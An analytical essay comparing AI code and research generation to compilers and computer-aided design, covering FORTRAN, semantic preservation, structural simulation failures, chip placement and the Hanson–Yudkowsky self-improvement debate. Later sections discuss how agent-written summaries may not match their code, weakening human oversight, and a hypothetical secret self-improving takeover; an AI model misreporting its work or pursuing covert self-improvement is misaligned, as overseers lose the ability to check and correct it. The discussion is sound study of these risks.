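A team at IBM under John Backus wrote the best-known early compiler, which translated FORTRAN, a language for scientific calculation. IBM released it in April 1957. The team had told customers that it would take about six months, but it took more than two years. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls that most of these customers did not believe the team. They had some reason not to, because earlier systems for "automatic programming" had slowed the computer down by a factor of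 five or ten, and their promoters had credited them with almost human abilities to understand what users wanted. Many were in fact clumsy programs for clerical tasks, full of exceptions.

Some of the resistance had more to do with status. In an earlier memoir, Backus (1976) compared 1950s programmers to a priesthood guarding its mysteries and quoted a 1954 report that some professional users had strongly opposed even decimal numbers.

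The FORTRAN team thought scientists would reject the language if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, so it put most of its effort into making them fast. The compiler analysed a program's loops and simulated the program to estimate which parts would run most often. It used the estimates to choose which values to keep in the machine's three index registers, which held the numbers programs used to step through lists of data.

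About a year and a half after FORTRAN's release, Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported that each statement produced seven machine instructions on average, and that users found the resulting programs about as fast as hand-written ones. A company that wrote programs under contract had found that each working instruction cost about a quarter as much as before. Programming and debugging had usually made up between half and three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem. Cutting that part to a quarter makes the whole job 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper, by the formula for Amdahl's law. Backus was reporting on his own system, with cost records from a single company, but the rate of adoption supports his account. By 1958, recent reports suggested that FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 computers of the type it ran on in the users' organisation. Nobody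 took this to mean that FORTRAN had done more than half of the programming, and the same caution applies when AI companies publish the share of their code that machines write.

The FORTRAN compiler also took over some of the method, namely how to arrange a calculation on a particular machine, although compilers are usually seen as belonging entirely to execution. Its output often astonished the people who had built it. It rearranged expressions beyond recognition, and the same statement might produce no instructions in one place and many in another. Backus said in 1958 that devising an efficient machine program requires thinking, in the sense that we would call it thinking if a person did it. But the compiler did not determine what the program was to calculate, and for each surprise someone on the team could explain how that part of the compiler had produced it.

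### What happened to programmers

The FORTRAN team wanted engineers and scientists to write their own programs, and by 1958 engineers and scientists were using FORTRAN to design jet engines and reactors and to forecast the weather. Others were writing programs to play chess and prove geometry theorems, and some of them told Backus that the work would have been virtually impossible in machine code. Part of the labour that compilers saved therefore went into programs that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

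This helps explain how employment in software could grow roughly 10,000-fold since the days of machine code, as Narayanan estimates, while each program took less work. But computers also became vastly cheaper and more numerous, and the growth is measured from a time when there were very few of them to program. The history shows that a job can employ more people even after much of it is automated, but not how much of the growth came from compilers.

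FORTRAN changed programmers' work less than its team had hoped. In their 1954 plan, they wrote that the system should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", and Backus later called them "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging. Programmers no longer had to manage machine addresses, but they still had to find the mistakes in their own statements.

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the computer scientist David Parnas remarked that "automatic programming" had always meant programming in a higher-level language than the one then available. Hopper's claim fits this pattern, because once compilers did what she had called programming, people used the word for writing the compiler's input.

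Each earlier language gave its users a way to say exactly what a program should do, and a compiler that followed it. If English and a language model continue that pattern, somebody who describes a program to the model in English is the next kind of programmer. Whether they do depends on what a compiler guarantees.

### What a compiler guarantees

The guarantee is semantic preservation, meaning that the translated program does what the original program specifies. The three-line program below takes a whole number *x*.

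```
a = x * 2
b = a / 2
return b
```

A program might double a whole number *x*, halve the result and return it. A simple compiler translates these steps line by line, while an optimising compiler may drop the arithmetic and return *x*. If the language's whole numbers have no upper limit, both translations give the right answer for every *x*, and the programmer doesn't need to know which one the compiler produced.

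Now suppose that the language stores each number in eight bits, which can hold values from −128 to 127, and that its definition makes larger results wrap round to the bottom of the range. If *x* is 100, doubling it gives 200, which wraps round to −56, and halving that gives −28. The simple translation returns −28 and the optimised one returns 100, so the optimisation is now a bug. In the language C, however, the official standard leaves the result undefined when a signed number grows too large, so both translations would be correct. A compiler preserves meaning only relative to a definition of the language. If *B* stands for the set of behaviours that the definition allows a program to have, a correct compiler satisfies

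$$B(\text{compiled program}) \subseteq B(\text{source program})$$

The compiled program may do only what the source program allowed. Where the source allows several behaviours, the compiler is free to pick one.

For most compilers, this condition is a goal that developers pursue by testing. CompCert, a compiler for most of C, is the best-known exception because it comes with a computer-checked mathematical proof that it meets the condition. In *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, the software engineer Aaron Eline (2026) reports that Csmith, a tool that tests compilers on randomly generated C programs, found many bugs in the optimising parts of C compilers but none in CompCert's verified optimiser. Even so, very few people use verified compilers.

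The guarantee is also limited to what the language defines. Cryptographic code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, because an attacker who can measure differences in timing may be able to work out the key. Most languages give programmers no way to state this requirement, so a correct compiler could remove the protection while making the program faster. The security company Trail of Bits describes this problem in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* and has written an extension to a widely used set of compiler tools that lets programmers require constant timing.

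### The claim that language models are the next compiler

Vivek Haldar proposed in *LLMs are compilers* that a language model translates English into a high-level language, much as a compiler translates C++ or Java into machine code. Good optimising compilers made skill in assembly language largely irrelevant, and on this view skill in today's languages may go the same way. (Whether a model could replace the compiler itself is a separate question. *AI Won’t Eat Compilers* (2025) argues that it could not feasibly do so, and the code that models write today normally still goes through one.)

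The most common objection is that compilers are deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and language models are not. Haldar replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that he was comparing two steps up in abstraction and never claimed that the two technologies share every property. He adds that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Modern programs run on systems that free unused memory at unpredictable moments and switch between tasks in an unpredictable order. Developers can manage a language model in the same way, with clear specifications, tests and human checks. Programming is well suited to this because anyone can run the code and see whether it works.

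Haldar is right that unpredictable parts do not rule out a reliable whole, but building one requires a way to detect when a part has failed. When one computer sends another a file over an unreliable network, both can calculate a short number from the file's contents, and if the numbers differ, the sender tries again. This works because success has an exact definition, which is that the file received is the same as the file sent. Most of Haldar's examples are similar, since clearing memory at a different moment may slow a program down but does not change its answer. When a language model writes a program from an English request, however, there is no original to compare the program with.

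Das (2025) notes that early compilers also produced inefficient or faulty code and met the same backlash as AI coding, and takes this as a reason not to dismiss AI on instinct. That is a fair warning, but it is weak evidence that AI will succeed, because people have also resisted plenty of technologies that failed. FORTRAN's critics mainly doubted that its programs would be fast enough, which could be tested by timing them, whereas many of today's objections are about whether the program does what its user wanted, which is harder to measure.

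### Nondeterminism

Trail of Bits argues against the comparison on the grounds of both determinism and semantic preservation. A model asked to "add error handling" to a function might catch errors, check the inputs, return error codes or write to a log, and it might choose differently each time.

The company's own examples of failure, however, have little to do with varying output. In one test, the author asked three leading models of the time to translate into Python a C function that adds one to a whole number. All three gave the same answer, which changed the function's meaning. C leaves the result undefined when the number becomes too large, while Python produces a larger number. A faithful translation would require knowing what the original programmer expected to happen in that case, which the code does not show.

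The other failure involved Vendetect, a program by the same author that looks for copied code. It crashed for one user, who asked Anthropic's model Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, a pattern that can exhaust a Python program's memory, and submitted a long rewrite. The rewrite stopped the crash, but Vendetect no longer produced results. The program had actually crashed because two of the user's files had names that differed only in a capital letter, and his computer's file system treated those names as the same. The function was safe because its inputs never made it call itself more than a few times. A deterministic model with the same information could easily have made the same mistake on every run.

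*Nondeterminism's not the problem* makes this a general argument with two thought experiments. A compiler that picked registers at random would produce a different machine program each time, but it would be just as useful, because every version would do what the source code specifies. Setting a language model's temperature parameter to zero removes the randomness with which it normally picks each next word. The model will then give the same answer each time, apart from small variations in how the computers run it, but the answer will be no more trustworthy. In terms of the formula, a correct compiler may vary its output as long as the program's behaviour stays within the allowed set.

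On this view, we can trust compiler output without reading it because programming languages, unlike prompts, have a definition. The Java language specification is 892 pages long, and if a program doesn't behave as specified, somebody can report a bug and fix it. When a model's output is disappointing, it often hasn't broken any rule.

Nondeterminism matters for one proposal, in which developers would keep only the English description and have a model write the program again each time they need it. Programmers already work this way with compilers, saving the source code and discarding the machine code if they like. But a model might fill the gaps in the description differently each time, and a bug that someone had already fixed could return. Most developers who use models save the generated code and continue to edit it, so they still treat the code as the source.

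### One prompt, two programs

Alperen Keles argues in *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers* that the main change is underspecification, because a natural-language prompt leaves gaps the model has to fill.

Suppose a developer asks a model to "let logged-in customers download an invoice by typing its number". Program A checks that the customer has logged in, finds the invoice and sends it. Program B also checks that the invoice belongs to that customer.

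| Request | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor who has not logged in asks for invoice 1041 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Alice asks for her own invoice, 1041 | Sends it | Sends it |
| Alice asks for Bob's invoice, 1042 | Sends it | Refuses |

Both programs satisfy the prompt as written, but program A lets any customer read every other customer's invoices by trying one number after another. Making the model deterministic would not help, because it might then write program A every time.

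Compilers also fill in details that source code leaves out, such as which register to use. But a programming language's definition separates what a program must do from what the compiler may choose, and programmers can look up which is which. Constant-time cryptography causes trouble because it is a rare case in which programmers care about something left to the compiler, in this case how running time varies. Prompts have no such definition, so decisions about privacy are left to the model in the same way as decisions about variable names.

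A good model may well write program B, because it has learned from its training data that invoices are private. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson considers this ability incredibly useful. His *LLMs are not calculators* (2025) gives the example of a social network in which only friends can see a user's posts. A model will correctly treat friendship as mutual and let users see their own posts, even if the specification contradicts this. A compiler that overrode its source program in this way would be broken. The model behaves more like a colleague who knows the field, and its users have to watch for wrong guesses. On one assignment, almost 80% of Jackson's students appear to have used automated coding tools against his advice, and the tools altered a shared framework that they should have left alone, apparently without the students noticing.

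Research instructions have the same kind of gap. "Remove the outliers and compare the two groups" does not define an outlier. One program might drop values more than two standard deviations from the mean and another might use three, and the groups may differ in only one of the analyses. A researcher who has not read the code may not know about this choice, though it is part of the study's method.

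Writing fuller prompts helps, up to a point. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* observes that a prompt precise enough to have a definite meaning starts to look like a programming language, and the user is writing code again. The user may also not yet know what to specify. In *Conversation* (2025), an exchange with Martin Fowler, the software developer Unmesh Joshi holds that a first specification is at best a hypothesis, because programmers make many design decisions only as they write the code and see what works. Joshi and Fowler therefore want the developer to stay in control while a project's basic concepts are still forming. Once the concepts are stable and have agreed names, a request such as "implement a controller to update a customer profile" leaves much less to guess, and generating code becomes more mechanical. The comparison with compilers becomes more accurate as a project matures,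 so it fits poorly for a new research project, where nobody yet knows which concepts will matter.

One reply to alpaylan describes another way to deal with gaps, which is to tell the agent to ask the user if one is present, and otherwise to make a decision and record it for later review. This brings some of the choices back to a person, but only those that the agent recognises as choices.

### How a compiler's bugs get fixed

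All the major compilers have bugs and none has been proved correct, so Eline does not think freedom from errors is the main difference between compilers and language models. He sees a production compiler as the work of a community. When somebody reports a bug, the developers can reliably find the faulty lines, repair them, and add a test that fails if the bug returns. Nobody can yet do this with a language model, because its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, and researchers cannot trace an error to particular numbers and correct them with confidence.

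The early history of FORTRAN fits this account well. The first version went out with many bugs. One installation received it as an unlabelled deck of punched cards and had to guess what it was. Backus recounts that for months afterwards, users across the country reported problems by telegram, letter and telephone. One member of the team passed each problem to whoever had written that section of the compiler, and sent the corrections to every installation. The team also gave each installation a complete listing of the program. Programmers came to trust FORTRAN partly through this process, without any proof that the compiler was correct.

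The thousands of people who use a compiler also agree on what each statement in the language should do, so a fault that one of them finds is a fault for everyone. Prompts are mostly one of a kind, and two users may reasonably disagree about whether the same output is wrong. Companies collect complaints about their models and train new versions on them, which probably makes many errors rarer, but they cannot point to a line of code and show that the fault is gone. The objection applies less to the programs that models write, which are ordinary code that a developer can correct and test.

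### What tests, types and proofs restore

The natural substitute for the compiler's guarantee is therefore a check on the generated program. The most common check is a test, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Tests caught the damage to Vendetect after the crash had disappeared, which had suggested success. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. Both programs would pass tests for the first two requests in the invoice table, and only a developer already worried about other people's invoices would write a test for the third. Testing every input is seldom possible. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years. Jackson adds that omissions are especially hard to check because nothing in the output shows what is missing.

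Types rule out a whole class of errors for every input. In a typed language, each value has a declared type, and the compiler rejects a program that uses the wrong one. A developer could create a type called "invoice that this customer owns", let only one carefully reviewed function produce such values, and allow the download page to send nothing else. Program A would then fail to compile, whether a person or a model had written it. Trail of Bits similarly suggests that models should assemble login modules whose security someone has already verified instead of writing their own. The protection is strong, but it requires a person to have thought of ownership beforehand.

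A formal proof provides the strongest check. The developer writes a specification in a mathematical language, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms that the program meets it for every possible input. The model can be unreliable, because the checker rejects any faulty proof. For some tasks, this could fully restore the compiler's guarantee of semantic preservation. When a model translates an existing program or makes it faster, the old program can serve as the specification, and the proof would show that the new program does only what the old one allowed. Even then, somebody would have to decide what the small C function should do when the number becomes too large. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* sees some promise in this approach but expects a slow and expensive compiler that sometimes fails. That is a fair description, since the system may search for a proof and not find one.

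A new program has no old one to compare it with, and its specification can have the same gap as the prompt. Program A, for example, would provably meet the specification "every logged-in customer can download the invoice whose number they type."

### Whether AI could help oversight as high-level languages did

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the work and using that understanding to steer it. They suggest that automation might narrow the gap, and compare this to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in assembly language while still having it behave roughly as they intend. They acknowledge in a footnote that compiler bugs, though rare, can still cause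 subtle problems.

High-level languages helped people keep track of larger programs, and the FORTRAN figures suggest how. If one statement stands for seven instructions, a reviewer who reads 100 statements has covered 700 instructions, and she can stop there because the compiler preserves the meaning of what she read. An AI agent can also write 700 lines of code and a 100-line summary. The summary is just as quick to read, but nothing ensures that the code matches it, so a reviewer who stops at the summary is relying on the agent's account of its own work. As it stands, the analogy therefore gives little support to the hope that AI agents will help people keep track of larger programs in the same way.

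The other reasons Chan and colleagues give do not depend on it. Automation could free researchers to spend more time on checking, agents leave detailed logs, and other AI systems could monitor them continuously. These are forms of inspection, and their value depends on how many faults they catch. Chan and colleagues also describe effects in the other direction: agents produce more work to review, their results may be harder to understand, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. High-level languages had a similarly mixed effect, since people used them to write larger programs, which needed more checking.

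The analogy would hold much better where a person writes a short specification and an agent has to prove that its code meets it. A reviewer could then read one line, such as "no customer ever receives another customer's invoice", without reading the code, much as a FORTRAN programmer could work without reading the machine instructions. This might work for some parts of AI research, such as rewriting a routine to run faster. It is much harder to see how to write a specification for choosing a dataset or handling outliers, where the researcher has to decide whether the choice suits the question.

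## Computer-aided design: from drawing aid to programs that propose designs

The comparison with design software is harder to make precise than the one with compilers, because "computer-aided design" (CAD) is a loose term. Engineers use it for programs that draw what the user specifies, and often also for programs that calculate how a design will behave, search for a shape, or arrange the parts of a chip. These programs leave very different amounts of work to the engineer. In design, the goal is what the product must do, the method is the form that will do it, execution is the drawing and calculating, and judgement is deciding whether the result is good enough to build.

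| Software | Goal | Method | Execution | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and modelling | Person | Person | Shared | Person |
| Simulation of a finished design | Person | Person | Program, using a model that a person set up | Person, relying on the program's numbers |
| Optimisation of a shape | Person, as loads, limits and a score | Mostly program | Program | Program ranks by the score, person accepts or rejects |
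| Chip synthesis and layout | Person | Person for the architecture, program for the arrangement | Program | Automatic checks, then person |

### Drawing and modelling

*Sketchpad* (Sutherland, 1963) presented a system that let a person and a computer "converse rapidly through the medium of line drawings". The user drew on a screen with a light pen and could then impose conditions on the drawing. To make a regular hexagon, for example, the user sketched a rough six-sided figure and required its corners to lie on a circle and its sides to be equal. The program then moved the corners until both conditions held. So even this early program worked out positions that the user had not given, but the user still chose what to draw and could see at once whether the hexagon was right.

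At about the same time, the US Air Force was funding a larger Computer-Aided Design Project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its leading figures included Douglas Ross, who had developed a language for programming machine tools, and Steven Coons, a mechanical engineer. Cardoso Llach's *Builders of the Vision* (2012) traces the project's ideas into Building Information Modelling, the practice of keeping a shared digital model of a building. A later book of the same title describes two of the project's hopes: that design would become a joint activity of people and machines, and that computers would be "perfect slaves" that took over the drudgery. Cardoso Llach's *Esclavos perfectos* follows the first idea into architecture, where Nicholas Negroponte used it to rethink what architects do.

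These hopes conflict, since only a partner contributes to the design. The drafting packages that most offices bought in the 1980s were much closer to slaves than to partners, and people usually have these packages in mind when they say that an engineer who uses CAD is still the engineer. But the founders had partly decided in advance that people should keep the creative work. The division of labour in drafting software is therefore weak evidence about what machines can do, because its makers were not trying to automate the creative work.

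### Simulation, and two structures that failed

Most engineers cannot calculate the stresses in a complicated structure directly. The finite element method divides the structure into many small pieces with simple behaviour and solves for all of them together. In the basic case, the program solves

$$K u = f$$

where *f* stands for the loads, *u* for the unknown movements of the points where the pieces meet, and *K* for the stiffness of the pieces and how they connect. The program then works out the stresses from the movements. An engineer decides how to divide the structure, which parts to include, where the loads act and what holds the structure in place.

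A correct program can give a badly wrong answer if the engineer divides the part into elements that are too large. Suppose a heavy rod hangs from a ceiling. Its top carries its whole weight and its bottom carries nothing. If the engineer models the rod as one simple element, the program reports the same pull along the whole length, equal to half the weight. This understates the pull at the top by 50%, and nothing in the output shows the error. With two elements, the program reports 75% of the weight for the top element, and with ten it reports 95%.

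The Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut had a roof of steel bars, about 91 by 110 metres, that rested on only four supports. Its engineers had departed from standard practice in several ways to save money. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020), they used the most advanced analysis software of the time to confirm that the design was safe. The roof collapsed under snow early on 18 January 1978, a few hours after about 5,000 basketball fans had left, and nobody was hurt.

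*Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) describes how much warning the engineers had. Once workers had lifted the frame into place, it sagged twice as far as the computer had predicted. The engineers said such differences between theory and reality were to be expected. A subcontractor then found that the frame had moved too much for the outer panels to fit, and the project manager told him to deal with it or be responsible for the delay. Later a member of the public complained about the sag, and the engineers again said the roof was safe.

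The city's investigators found that some bars on the east and west edges were overloaded by 852%, or carrying about nine and a half times what they should have. The computer model included only the main bars and applied the roof's weight only at the main joints. Some of the real roof's weight fell on the middle of the bars, which also had much weaker bracing than the designers had assumed. The investigators thought a fuller model would have revealed the danger. A second firm agreed that there were gross design errors but thought the bars had failed by twisting rather than bowing sideways. A consultant for the architect's insurers blamed a weld on the scoreboard, and none of the three blamed the software.

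It was much harder to say who was at fault. The work was split into five subcontracts, and the construction manager had refused to hire a structural engineer to inspect it, calling this a waste of money. Afterwards he said he wasn't responsible because the design had been wrong. All the parties settled out of court six years later, so the case set no legal precedent.

The error at Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, was more like the hanging rod case. The platform's concrete base had 24 cells, with small triangular spaces called tricells where the cells met. The tricell walls had to withstand the water pressure, and in August 1991 one gave way while the builders were lowering the base into a fjord for a test. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reports that an inaccurate finite element model underestimated the shear stresses by 47%, and puts the loss at about $700 million. NAFEMS (2016),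 an association for engineering simulation, puts the underestimate at about 45%. The real stress was therefore between 1.8 and 1.9 times the calculated one.

The wall had no stirrups (steel loops that resist shear) because the analysis had underestimated the shear, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*. Extending the stirrups further up, or making certain other bars about half a metre longer, would have let the joint resist roughly another 20 metres of water. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) attributes the failure to two simultaneous errors, one in the analysis and one in the arrangement of the steel, and calls for more teaching of basic structural mechanics. The platform's owner, Statoil, also attributed the loss to design errors, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991).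 The contractor, Norwegian Contractors, also built the replacement.

In both cases the engineers had set up the models and could check them, so the usual reason for holding the user responsible applied. At Hartford, a tape measure was enough to check the model. Investigators of the Sleipner accident later argued that fairly simple hand calculations would have shown that the shear was too large. If an AI agent chooses the elements and loads and runs the analysis, the engineer can still do these checks, but she will know less about which assumptions to doubt.

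### Programs that find the shape

People had drawn both of those structures before the computer analysed them. In topology optimisation, the engineer instead specifies the space a part may occupy, its supports, its loads and how much material is available, and the program calculates where the material should go. Martin Bendsøe and Noboru Kikuchi published the founding paper in 1988. A common version of the method works as follows.

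1. Divide the permitted space into small elements and give each the same density, say 0.4 if the part may fill 40% of the space.
2. Run a finite element analysis to find how far the part bends under the loads.
3. Calculate how much stiffness the part would lose if each element became slightly less dense.
4. Move material from elements where it contributes little to elements where it contributes a lot, keeping the total the same.
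5. Average each element's result with its neighbours' to prevent patterns that only look strong because of the way the space has been divided.
6. Repeat until the shape stops changing.

The program is looking for the densities *ρ* that minimise the work the loads do in bending the part, which is the sum of each load times the movement at the point where it acts:

$$\min_{\rho}\; f^{T}u \quad \text{subject to} \quad K(\rho)\,u = f \quad \text{and} \quad \text{average density} \le V$$

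Here *V* is the share of the space that the part may fill. A factory cannot usually make an element that is half steel and half air, so the method penalizes such elements, typically by setting an element's stiffness in proportion to the cube of its density. Half the material then gives only an eighth of the stiffness, and most elements end up almost solid or almost empty. The result often looks like bone or tree branches, and may be a shape the engineer had never thought of.

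The finished part is good only for the loads in the problem statement. If an engineer asks for a bracket that carries a weight hanging straight down, the program will remove material that would have helped only against a push from the side. This solves the stated problem, but the bracket may snap if somebody leans on it. Engineers therefore add more loads to the statement, but they have to think of them first. An unstated requirement is more dangerous here than in compiling, because an optimiser removes material that doesn't improve the score, while a compiler has no particular tendency to sacrifice what the programmer forgot to mention.

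Software companies use the name "generative design" for programs that repeat such searches with different materials and manufacturing methods and give the engineer many candidates. In 2018 General Motors and the software company Autodesk announced a seat bracket designed with such a program. The software produced more than 150 options. The chosen design was a single piece that replaced eight and, according to the companies, was 40% lighter and 20% stronger. Instead of drawing the bracket, the engineers stated the problem and chose among the software's designs.

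NASA used a different kind of search to design an antenna for its Space Technology 5 mission, launched in March 2006. The mission's three small satellites needed an antenna no more than about 15 centimetres across. In *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2006), Gregory Hornby and colleagues describe their program, which represented each candidate as a list of instructions for bending a wire, such as "go forward this far" and "turn by this angle". The program began with random lists, simulated the antenna that each one described, and scored it on how well it sent and received signals in the required directions. It then altered and recombined the better lists to produce the next generation, and after many generations it produced antennas that looked like crumpled paper clips.

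Hornby and colleagues reported that two evolved antennas together reached an efficiency of 93%, against 38% for two conventional helical antennas. The first evolved prototype took about three person-months, compared with five for the conventional antenna. When the mission's planned orbit changed and the old design no longer met the requirements, the team altered the scoring and had a new prototype in about a month. People still chose the requirements, the set of bending instructions and the simulator, and they tested the physical antenna before flying it, but nobody supplied the shape or the idea behind it. Of the older design software described here, this comes closest to an AI system that proposes its own approach. NASA could accept the design without understanding it because its performance could be measured in a test chamber.

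### Software that lays out chips

Chip designers have delegated more of their work to software than almost any other engineers, because nobody could place billions of transistors by hand. They use a specialised language to describe what a circuit should do. A logic synthesis program turns the description into a network of simple components called gates, a placement program positions each gate, and a routing program draws the wires between them.

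Synthesis is the part of design software that most resembles a compiler. The description of a circuit defines its behaviour exactly, and a separate program can prove that the network of gates produced from it behaves the same way, just as compiled code should preserve the meaning of its source. Placement has no single right answer. Programs search for an arrangement that keeps the wires short without crowding them, and they stop at a good one because checking every possible arrangement would take far too long.

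Google's attempt to improve placement led to a long dispute. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to place a chip's large blocks one at a time, with a reward based on estimated wire length and crowding. They claimed that in under six hours the method produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, and Google used it in designing its own AI chips. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques and a commercial program often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that this test had skipped the training on earlier chips and used far too little computing power. Igor Markov, who works for the chip-design software company Synopsys, called the original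 claims unsupported. *Nature* investigated and kept the paper, publishing an addendum in 2024.

Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because Google's best evidence concerns chips whose designs it does not publish. Both sides accept that a program can place the blocks, but they disagree about whether the learned method beats older ones, some of which date from the 1980s.

### Drafters and engineers

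Drawing programs most directly took over the work of drafters, who turned engineers' sketches into finished drawings. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 310,000 drafters' jobs in 1996, 252,000 in 2008 and 200,000 in 2018. The comparison is rough because the Bureau changed its classification of occupations during that time, and recessions and the decline of manufacturing probably account for part of the fall. But the Bureau also notes in its outlook for the occupation that CAD makes drafters more productive and lets engineers and architects do work they used to give to drafters. Jobs for civil engineers rose from about 196,000 in 1996 to 327,000 in 2018.

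This history differs from that of programmers, whose numbers grew enormously as their tools improved. People who say that "the engineer is still the engineer" are describing the profession that kept setting the goals and making the judgements. Drafters, who mostly carried out other people's plans, are often no longer there. The corresponding question for research is how many people have jobs that are mainly of that kind.

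The effect on skill is harder to measure than the effect on jobs, because a job count would not show the loss of informal exchange between engineers, drafters, and machinists. The sociologist Kathryn Henderson spent time with design engineers for *On Line and On Paper* (1999). She found that people gathered around sketches and paper drawings, argued, and scribbled corrections, which brought the knowledge of drafters and machinists into the design. Early CAD systems made drawings harder to share and alter informally, so engineers kept sketching on paper, sometimes despite managers' plans for a paperless process.

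Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote about failures, was more worried that engineers would lose their sense of whether a number is plausible. A slide rule gives only about three digits and no decimal point, so its users had to estimate the size of every answer themselves. A computer prints many digits and doesn't require an estimate. Martin and Delatte cite his discussion of the Hartford collapse as an argument that engineers must be able to tell whether computer results make sense. The example is persuasive, but one collapse cannot show that engineers as a group had become worse at this, and bridges also fell down when engineers used slide rules.

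RAND's *In Defense of Drudgery* (2025) extends the worry to AI. It argues that outstanding programmers all began as middling ones and improved through routine work, so automating that work removes the path to expertise. It also says that CAD made hand drafting obsolete "for the better", although its author had learned to draft with pencil and eraser. Both claims can be true if only some routine work teaches what the later job requires. Ruling neat lines may teach an engineer little about structures, but estimating a stress by hand teaches her what a wrong answer looks like. To apply this to research, we would need to know which chores are instructive. The essay suggests that searching the literature is one of them, because people who do it notice errors and come across ideas they were not looking for.

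### Why better chips did not produce runaway progress

Chip-design software runs faster on faster chips, which helps engineers design the next generation. Google's placement method used AI chips to train a program that helped lay out later AI chips. This loop between chips and design software has existed for decades, and the number of transistors on a chip has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate, without the runaway acceleration that some people expect when AI systems help to build better AI systems. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* cites this loop as an example of diminishing feedback.

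The economist Robin Hanson made a general argument of this kind in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which was later collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson pointed out that people constantly use tools to improve other tools, often in cycles, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history had substantially changed the rate of economic growth. He then imagined a company, UberTool, that planned to improve its own tools in secret until it could take over the world, and asked what would persuade an investor that this might work.

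Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's skilled team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had an enormous head start, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small group of AI systems that improve themselves should be any more likely to succeed if UberTool is implausible.

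Yudkowsky answered that all these loops pass through the human brain, which stays the same even as people invent writing, science and computers. He called the brain a "protected interpreter" running untouched in the background. An AI system that could redesign itself would have no such fixed part.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, applied this to chips, in reply to a commenter, Tim Tyler, who had argued that their development already fed on itself. Suppose that engineers at the chipmaker Intel had to work with computers from 1998, or received sealed computers from 2018. Yudkowsky guessed that neither would matter much, and that a doubling which normally took 18 months might take 17 or 19. Now suppose that the engineers were themselves simulated minds running on the chips they designed. Each doubling of chip speed would also double the speed at which they thought and worked.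 If the first doubling took 18 months, the second would take nine and the third four and a half, and the whole endless series would fit into 36 months. In continuous form, with *y* for the time the engineers have experienced and *t* for calendar time, the model is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^{y} \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = -\ln(C - t)$$

which goes to infinity at the finite time *C*. Yudkowsky did not think that this would literally happen, because physics would intervene and chip technology might stall. He was trying to show the difference between engineers *using* computers and engineers *running on* them.

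Yudkowsky's guess about Intel is the weakest step. He said he could not answer the question because he did not work there, and another commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a computer from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together at a tolerable cost, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new manufacturing methods might be an exception. Hanson objected more generally that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without any acceleration, and that the model left out things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include. Yudkowsky agreed that a loop need not take off, and that most self-improving systems would not.

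We can express the disagreement with two numbers, *a* and *b*. Suppose each doubling of the technology multiplies effective research effort by 2^*a* and makes the next doubling 2^*b* times as hard. If nothing else changes, each doubling takes 2^(*b*−*a*) times as long as the one before.

| Case | *a* | *b* | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools help a little, problems get harder | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.15 times as long |
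| Tools do all the research, problems get harder | 1 | 0.3 | 0.62 times as long |
| Yudkowsky's simulated engineers | 1 | 0 | Half as long |

The values in the first two rows are only illustrative, but chips seem to have become harder to improve. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the usual rate of doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Companies kept progress steady by hiring more researchers, in addition to whatever they gained from better software. This helps explain why the loop never led to runaway progress, and is consistent with both sides of the debate.

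The history of chips counts against rapid AI progress only if *a* stays small or *b* is large enough to cancel the gain. The first would hold if AI systems continue to act as chip-design software did, speeding up some steps while people supply the ideas and the judgement. The second could hold even when machines do most of the research, for example because experiments and factories take as long as ever. For Yudkowsky's side to be right, AI systems must take over the steps that limit progress, including the judgement, and each improvement must yield more research than the next one requires. We can learn quite a lot about *b* from the chip case, since there is no obvious reason why problems should stop getting harder when a machine works on them. We can learn very little from it about *a* for a system that replaces the designers, because no chip-design program ever replaced them.

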